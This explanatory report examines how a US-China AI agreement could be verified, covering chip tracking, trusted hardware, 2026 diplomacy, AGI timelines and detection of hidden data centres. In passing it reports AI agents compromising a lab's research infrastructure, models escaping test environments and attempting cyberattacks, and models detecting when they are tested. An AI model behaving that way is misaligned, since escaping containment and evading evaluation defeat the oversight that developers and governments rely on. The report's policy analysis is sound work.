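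Exporters would check users by searching company filings for hidden owners before a sale. This can expose a shell company but doesn't show what happens to the chips later. To check how the chips are used, exporters would ask whether the buyer's stated purpose fits its business, or auditors would compare the capacity that cloud companies give each customer with their records. None of the ten methods shows what a chip is computing.

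### What could a treaty reuse?

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test tools that an international agreement might need. The chip registry, the random selection and the experience of catching fakes would carry over well, but the way the system is run would not. BIS chooses the serial numbers, American diplomats receive the chips, and Nvidia holds the keys and runs the servers. Under an agreement, China would need an equal part in all of this, including checks on chips in the United States.

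A treaty would also have to cover chips that no American company exported. Even an accurate registry of Nvidia exports would miss every chip Huawei makes. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar problem when its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. The agency later began to assess a country's capabilities as a whole, using many kinds of information.

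### How could rivals trust the same hardware?

Neither the Chinese nor the American military will trust a location check made in the other country, so both need a way to confirm for themselves that the device does only what it should.

Two rival governments could start with an open design. If both have the circuit layout and firmware of a device such as a network tap, their engineers can search it for hidden functions. This is realistic for a small device but much less so for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, and Nvidia and Huawei would not want to publish their designs. Off-chip devices therefore suit rivals better, even though some reveal less.

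An open design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. To check, the two sides could take finished devices apart and compare the circuits with the agreed layout under a microscope. They would have to choose the samples at random after production, so that the maker couldn't prepare clean ones. Suppose each government picks 50 devices from a batch of 1,000. If the maker has altered 50 of them, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is under 1%. If it has altered only one, the chance is 90%. The system therefore has to tolerate an occasional bad device, for example by putting taps from two different makers on the same cable.

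Someone also has to control the keys. Requiring both governments to sign new firmware would stop either from secretly changing the rules, but it would also let either block an urgent security fix. FlexHEG's designers suggested requiring five of seven signatures instead, which would keep any one signer from blocking an update but would require more parties that both sides trust. If only the manufacturer creates the keys that identify each device, it could keep copies and forge replies, so each government might add a key of its own.

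This requires the two countries' engineers to work together for years on equipment that both sides will try to break, but it doesn't require the countries to buy from the same factory. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat mutually trusted research as a subject in itself. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, and its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and name three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

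Those labels fit methods already under discussion. Inspections and audits are forms of oversight, signed records and Shavit's training transcripts are forms of proof, and taps or chip tracking rely on infrastructure. Compute is only part of what the two countries might check. Shih and colleagues stress that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on an agenda, but this is a much smaller step than governments agreeing to inspections.

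### US-China diplomacy in 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asked the US government not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

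The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted three researchers who expanded on this. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The experts a state newspaper chooses are a better guide to official opinion than to what Chinese researchers generally think, but any government in China's position would think of Xiang's objection.

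On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, during trade talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described an AI dialogue held during those talks as the countries' first (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

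After Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

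Within about a week, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Bessent was more encouraging on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

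Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm, hour-long meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

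Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions "other safeguards" but no inspections. Counting chips wouldn't help verify this promise, since it concerns who approves an attack. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on training. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

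### Would a threat bring China to an agreement?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think the United States will need to apply pressure. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. They wrote in early October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development, and after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

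The earlier inequality shows when such a threat can work. Let $T$ be the harm to China from restrictions that would end, or never begin, if it signed. China then signs if

$$qR + T > L + I$$

Restrictions that stay in place whatever China does are not part of $T$, because signing doesn't remove them. A deal that fixed China in second place would also raise $L$, perhaps by more than any threat could offset. Goldstein and Salib's proposal at least addresses both problems, since the pressure is meant to secure something China could agree to and the restraint would apply to both sides. As Stan describes them, the restrictions Amodei requested were not an offer of this kind.

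It is hard to say how large $T$ is. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued a year earlier that China didn't want the chips on offer. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so the weak demand probably reflects their government's priorities more than their own. But that government would be the one signing the treaty, and it has shown that it will forgo good chips to protect its own industry.

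Chatham House doubts that chips are a good bargaining tool. It criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating them as something to withhold or trade, because smuggling, better algorithms and useful small models all weaken the leverage chips provide. It proposes combining compute thresholds with restrictions on how models are used and checks on who gets access through the cloud, since evading all three is harder than evading one. These measures would need shared rules among allies, and they are better suited to controlling adversaries than to reaching an agreement with one.

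Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, so the United States probably has something to offer China by lifting them. It would be harder to make China believe the offer. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and the United States has allowed, restricted and again allowed chip sales, so China may not trust a promise to lift controls. The United States also tightened the controls in November, which leaves it less to threaten to withhold.

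China also has leverage. The National Interest attributes the 2025 loosening of American chip controls to fear of trade disruption, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing cares more about strengthening its long-term position than about breakthroughs with Trump. If so, Beijing may respond to a new threat by spending more on Huawei and SMIC.

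The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. China agreed to the AI dialogue less than two weeks after denouncing Amodei's essay, and Xi received Trump warmly three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Restrictions evidently don't prevent cooperation that requires little commitment. Inspections would require far more trust, and a government that sees the chip rules as an attempt to hold it back has good reason to suspect that inspectors would serve the same purpose.

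Leverage is therefore most likely to help if the United States ties it to a specific agreement and accepts the same inspections itself. It could relax the controls in stages, such as by releasing a shipment of chips to monitored data centres after each round of inspections. Either side could then stop if the other broke its word, so neither would have to rely on a distant promise. This would give China more computing power, as supporters of export controls would object, so the United States would have to value the limits on Chinese AI more than the lead it gave up.

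This kind of bargain has its own deadline, because $T$ shrinks as Huawei's chips improve and its output grows. If Washington needs to offer chips to obtain China's consent, it has to do so while China still wants them, though the inspections could continue long afterwards.

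## Is there enough time before very capable AI arrives?

Huawei's progress limits the time available for a deal on chips, but very capable AI may arrive before that time runs out. If AI that can do frontier research arrives in 2028, the United States and its allies will probably still control most of the chip supply, but chips with new verification circuits won't be in use yet. If it arrives in 2040, most chips could have the circuits, but the United States and its allies may have lost control of the supply long before. The time available also depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Governments would have years to improve a weak checking system in a slow takeoff, but months in a fast one.

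### When might it arrive?

Most public forecasts are about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term people use to mean different things. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg distinguished "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people can, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thinking, including new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before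 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If it arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also uses AGI to mean the full range of human abilities, but he expects it within two to three years of October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026).

OpenAI's target is closer to what a treaty would cover. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI means a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. By its own measurements, it has already built a research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

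Many researchers have expected a longer wait. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That is a stricter definition than Legg's, which explains part of the gap. But in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, AGI will require a new idea, and nobody can predict when it will come.

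Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes two ways such a stall might happen. More data and compute may not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, or chip factories and power grids may limit AI progress. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability that Anthropic can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

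Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. If OpenAI's target, now 15 months away, slipped in the same proportion, it would be met between March 2028 and September 2030. That whole range falls before 2032, the earlier of Ansari's two dates for the end of concentrated chipmaking. However, 18 months is a short record and provides little evidence about whether progress could stall in 2029.

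### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then studied how much AI contributed to each type, and a separate Claude model graded the result. "Led" means that AI did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

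The share of work that AI leads is not the same as the speed of research. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$m = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did its 26% of the research work instantly and changed nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If it made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast, research would be twice as fast. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

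OpenAI's figures also show AI agents' role in research growing quickly, with people still involved. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every human workday, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

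How fast takeoff is may depend on research judgement, which still comes mostly from humans. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had models suggest the next step. In April 2026, its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model the previous November. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark think AI companies are heading for a middle path, in which AI does most of the work and people choose the direction. That would probably mean a slower takeoff than one in which AI systems design their own successors.

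### Four cases

In the table below, "early" means that AI capable of doing frontier research arrives by the end of 2028. "Late" means it arrives in 2037 or later, after Ansari's optimistic closing date. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one several years.

| Arrival and takeoff | What binds | What could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | Political agreement, which has to come before takeoff | Inspections, cameras, power cut-offs and firmware updates |
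| Early, slow | Hardware lead time, then falling compute needs | The same at first, tested retrofits from about 2031, and new circuits in most chips between 2032 and 2034 |
| Late, fast | Chip dispersal before takeoff, then falling compute needs | New circuits and tested retrofits, if governments install them beforehand |
| Late, slow | Chip dispersal | New circuits and tested retrofits, with time to correct mistakes |

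If very capable AI arrives early, on-chip features won't be ready in time. Feynman's design deadline has passed, and even the first chips of the next generation would come too late. Governments would have to rely on new firmware, inspectors and equipment added to existing buildings. The spread of chip factories would hardly matter, because most of the chips that could train a dangerous model by 2028 already exist or will come from TSMC. It would matter more if an agreement set a very low compute limit, because Huawei's present output might already be enough to break it.

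If very capable AI arrives late, there is time for several generations of new chips. But by then a supply chain in China or elsewhere could be making large numbers of chips without verification features, so governments would need to bring new chipmakers into the agreement as they appeared. Falling compute needs might be less of a problem if AI arrives late because progress stalls, since algorithms would probably be improving more slowly too.

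Starting work on new circuits now matters most if dangerous AI arrives between these extremes, in the early 2030s. Legg's range for full AGI overlaps with the mid-2032 to late 2034 range that the CNAS and Ansari estimates give for new hardware, so a two-year delay could determine whether the hardware is ready before AGI arrives. Warnings about 2027 or 2028 are better arguments for inspectors and retrofits than for new circuits.

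### Faster research on both sides

AI can help engineers build verification tools, but it can also help developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. Suppose AI makes all research $m$ times as fast. If the compute needed for a given ability was falling by a factor of $r$ each year, it now falls by a factor of $r^m$. For example, if the requirement was falling tenfold a year and research doubles in speed, it now falls a hundredfold a year, and going from 100,000 chips to 10,000 takes six months instead of a year.

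Verification hardware gains less, because only part of the schedule is research:

$$T = \frac{T_R}{m} + T_D$$

Doubling the speed of research shortens Ansari's total from 5.5–8 years to 4.75–6 years. Even if AI did the research instantly, his four years of deployment would last until the end of 2030, since factories have to make the chips and owners have to install them. Better retrofits could benefit more from faster research, because much of the remaining work on them is design and testing.

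The formula for compute needs probably overstates the danger, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments, not only ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Inspectors are very unlikely to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would still want a big cluster for testing. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research.

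AIs that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices. A secret laboratory with a few hundred H100s would have to split them between its AI researchers and their experiments. This constraint helps inspectors for now, but it will help less if small models become good enough to do the research on consumer hardware.

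Replacing staff with AI leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, but inspectors could watch AIs doing research far more closely than the law would allow them to watch people. Another AI could read all the code at a declared laboratory and report only violations, without showing the owner's secrets to a human inspector. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the monitoring AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

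Results so far suggest that AI is good at both kinds of work when the goal is clear. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The models averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a separate test, AI agents worked on the safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

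Breaking into a network tap also has a clear goal, so AI could probably soon speed up the testing of retrofits, but it can't make rival governments trust the results any faster. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to use AI labour to make training more efficient and little reason to use it for verification, so governments may have to pay for that work.

### Could a slowdown or a warning incident buy time?

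Suppose dangerous AI is $a$ years away at the present pace and a verification method takes $L$ years to build. To leave enough time, developers would have to slow progress to a fraction

$$s \leq \frac{a}{L}$$

of its current speed. OpenAI's automated researcher is 1.25 years away and the faster on-chip schedule takes 5.5 years, so progress would have to drop to 23% of its present speed. For the taps and the trusted data centre, which might take five years, it would have to drop to 25%.

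Rivals would need to check a slowdown that deep from the first day. Governments would have to begin with cameras, inspectors and power cut-offs, and use the time to build better tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that this would be enough, because inspectors would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, making an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at declared sites, but it does little about hidden ones. A long slowdown would also give chip factories time to spread and smugglers time to hide more chips, so factories should start registering chips when it begins.

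The public might support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The paper's scenario for a joint slowdown starts after a warning incident.

Such incidents have already happened. In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its Astra model further after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. A treaty that paused only one kind of model could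 have the same result, so it would also need to control how the freed chips were used.

The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed opinion more than policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed to models that had escaped containment and urged the United States and China to create more time for safety work. The two governments have since agreed to talks but not to inspections.

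A worse incident might lead governments to sign an agreement quickly, but it would shorten only the negotiation. They could still use only the verification tools that engineers had already built. The incident would also have to come before takeoff, and a fast takeoff might leave very little time between the first clear warning and AI that nobody could control.

### What would a verifiable pause require?

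Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Favaro and Clark, this would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark think this is possible in principle but harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which developer was in the lead.

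The starting condition may be especially difficult to judge. One natural choice is the point at which AI speeds up research by an agreed amount. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic to measure such a speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Rival governments would have less access and more reason to disagree. A starting condition based on the number of chips in a cluster would be much easier to check, though it would be a worse measure of danger.

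In June, the Council on Foreign Relations published Gordon Goldstein's reply to Anthropic, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Goldstein, who is not the Goldstein who co-wrote with Salib, agrees with the warning but thinks Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Some of his claims about the technology go too far. He predicts that AI development will become "instantaneous", which ignores the time that experiments and training take, and he mistakes the 52-fold result for an increase in the speed of the model itself.

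Goldstein's political objections are better. Favaro and Clark never mention China, although a pause that left it out would fail their own test. Goldstein doubts that China would join, because he thinks its interest in safeguards is largely a way to weaken the American lead. He also argues that a pause can't be enforced without control of the chip supply chain, including physical verification. He is probably right about a pause of many years, since unregistered chips would keep accumulating. Controlling the supply chain matters less for a pause that begins in 2027, because tens of millions of H100-equivalents will already have left the factory. Inspectors at the data centres could switch those off, which stopping production at TSMC wouldn't do.

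Goldstein and Anthropic agree that time is the main obstacle. Favaro and Clark write that earlier verification systems, such as the one for the 1987 missile treaty, took decades to build, and add, "We don't have that long." Decades may be too pessimistic for the diplomacy, since negotiations for that treaty took six years, from 1981 to 1987. But six years of negotiations starting now would last until the end of 2032, more than four years after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

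## Can energy, buildings and the models themselves supply the evidence instead?

An agreement signed in the 2030s might have to work without reliable chip records, because by then new chipmakers could be selling unregistered chips and older chips could have changed owners several times. Inspectors would then have to look for evidence of forbidden work in buildings, electricity use, finished models and what staff know.

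*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, gives a standard for judging such evidence. Ideally, it should be very likely to reveal cheating, and should do so before the country has gained a meaningful advantage. Some of the substitutes for chip records can't give such early warning. Chip records can, because inspectors may notice that chips are missing before anybody has trained a model on them.

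### Cooling

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data centre to recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what sites of three sizes would look like if nobody tried to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this | Can inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | Mostly |
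| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building | No visible signature |

Cooling towers of this type make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A site with a thousand H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

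Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same equipment, and a government can close its airspace to them.

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which looks for data centres in satellite images, gives this analysis some experimental support. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

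Four misses are too few to establish a limit. A program that normally found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on this one analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

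They don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings in a real search, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that the world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

Researchers can rule out many false alarms with other records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. But a correctly identified building may still be legal. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Inspectors would have to go inside to learn more.

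### Electricity

A data centre can also show up in a power company's records, because it draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

A power company would notice a data centre drawing 10 megawatts, but might not know it was a data centre. Smelters, paper mills, chip fabs and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, a data centre could pass for a cold-storage warehouse or a large hospital. At 100 kilowatts, it would be one of millions of similar customers.

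Inspectors need the power company's cooperation to see these records, and a cheat can avoid the company by generating electricity on site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government could probably power a large secret site without using the grid. American policy may also encourage more legitimate data centres to build their own power plants, which would make a private plant look less suspicious.

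A limit measured in megawatts gets weaker as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of AI supercomputers per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. If inspectors can't find sites below 10 megawatts, the amount of computing power that one such site can hold after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = 10{,}000 \times 1.34^{t}$$

After five years, a small site could hold the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a forbidden model tenfold a year, the site becomes about 13 times more useful to a cheat each year, even though its electricity use stays the same.

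The largest sites are becoming easier to see. If the trends in the same study continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. An agreement that covered only the biggest runs could rely on evidence from buildings and power use for a long time, unless developers split those runs between many sites.

### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The obvious methods are to put the chips underground or in a building that looks like something else. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but not search a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic wouldn't help much either, because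 the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. This should work well against a careless owner, but it works less well against a government that buries its chips and generates its own power, because those precautions defeat both checks.

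The sea is another possible hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a government could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Seawater would cool them well, and existing submarine cables can carry far more power than the chips would need. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians often have to unplug a part or clean a fibre by hand, which is extremely hard to do underwater.

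Building such a site would be easier to detect than running it, because only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would be more likely to choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where construction attracts little attention and repairs are simple.

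Construction leaves evidence only while it is going on, so a site finished before the agreement might escape notice. Governments can partly solve this by keeping satellite images now and searching them later. Epoch AI already buys old images as well as ordering new ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest using documents from data centre suppliers, since data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips. However, tens of thousands of firms can do ordinary construction and cooling work, so these suppliers would be much harder to watch than the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory.

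*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes how the United States and China might jointly control AI. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is an 80% range, and the project says its members disagreed about the question. With the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, the range is 53,000 to 740,000 H100-equivalents.

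These figures depend on chip records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that investigators would find the giant data centres by their size and trace most other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Without those records, the share of chips that stays hidden could be much larger.

No technical analysis can determine how much hidden compute is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they couldn't agree on how many yearly inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. Governments that can't find small data centres might similarly settle for an agreement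 limited to large ones.

### What could a model reveal?

Inspectors who can't account for the chips could test the models trained on them. Suppose an agreement has frozen AI development. If a company then releases a model much better than its declared training can explain, the company may have used hidden compute or forbidden research. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft US-China treaty, includes such tests among the methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026). He thinks they would be most useful where governments refuse closer monitoring.

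Estimating a model's training compute from the model itself is difficult, even with a copy of the weights. An inspector can count the model's parameters, but the compute used also depends on the number of tokens in the training data. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train on one trillion tokens and $6 \times 10^{24}$ on 15 trillion. Both runs would produce a file of the same size, but only the first would be legal under the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations.

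A model's ability is equally ambiguous evidence. If it performs as well as one trained with ten times the permitted compute, its owner may have broken the limit. But a year of better algorithms, distillation from a stronger model, or more computation at inference could have the same effect. Researchers also can't yet reliably predict how capable a model will be from its training compute and data. Tests are becoming less trustworthy too, because newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that a surprising result can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation.

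Inspectors could learn more from training records, by checking the code for forbidden methods and the data for forbidden material. For example, if an agreement restricted training on the output of other models, inspectors could search the data with a program that detects AI-written text. The owner might hand over false data, so inspectors would need proof that the data they received produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways of checking this in 2023, but Scher says these methods need more research before inspectors can use them.

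Inspectors could also collect scientific papers to look for signs of undeclared AI work, as the IAEA routinely does for nuclear work. Some researchers might even publish forbidden results because they object to the ban. Inspectors could compare a company's product releases with its records as well.

All of this requires access to the model, its records or something its owner has published. If a government keeps a model secret, inspectors have nothing to test. Other countries might eventually notice its effects, such as unusually skilful cyberattacks, but by then the forbidden model would already exist. Evidence from models can therefore help to police companies that operate in the open, but it gives no early warning of a secret project.

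### People and research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether people are doing forbidden AI research.

| What they target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work, search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, tests of new models |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on how people use models |
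| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Security at AI companies, limits on releasing weights |

Scher notes that five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense, because they prevent violations without detecting them. Seventeen deal with organisations or chips that inspectors already know about. Only the eight in the first row are meant to find undeclared projects, and he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work are the best of these.

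Most of the eight have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the host can't refuse. No country has ever demanded one, so governments may hesitate to act on a suspicion even when a treaty lets them.

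Whistleblowing works best against big projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. A project with 300 insiders then has a 95% chance of being exposed within a year, but one with 20 has only an 18% chance. The 1% is invented, and real insiders influence each other, but a smaller team is less likely to be exposed under any reasonable assumption.

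Smuggling shows how much informers, journalists and prosecutors can miss. The central estimate in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* is that public allegations cover less than half of the computing power smuggled into China. A disciplined government project could well keep its secrets better than smugglers, who have to deal with many buyers and middlemen.

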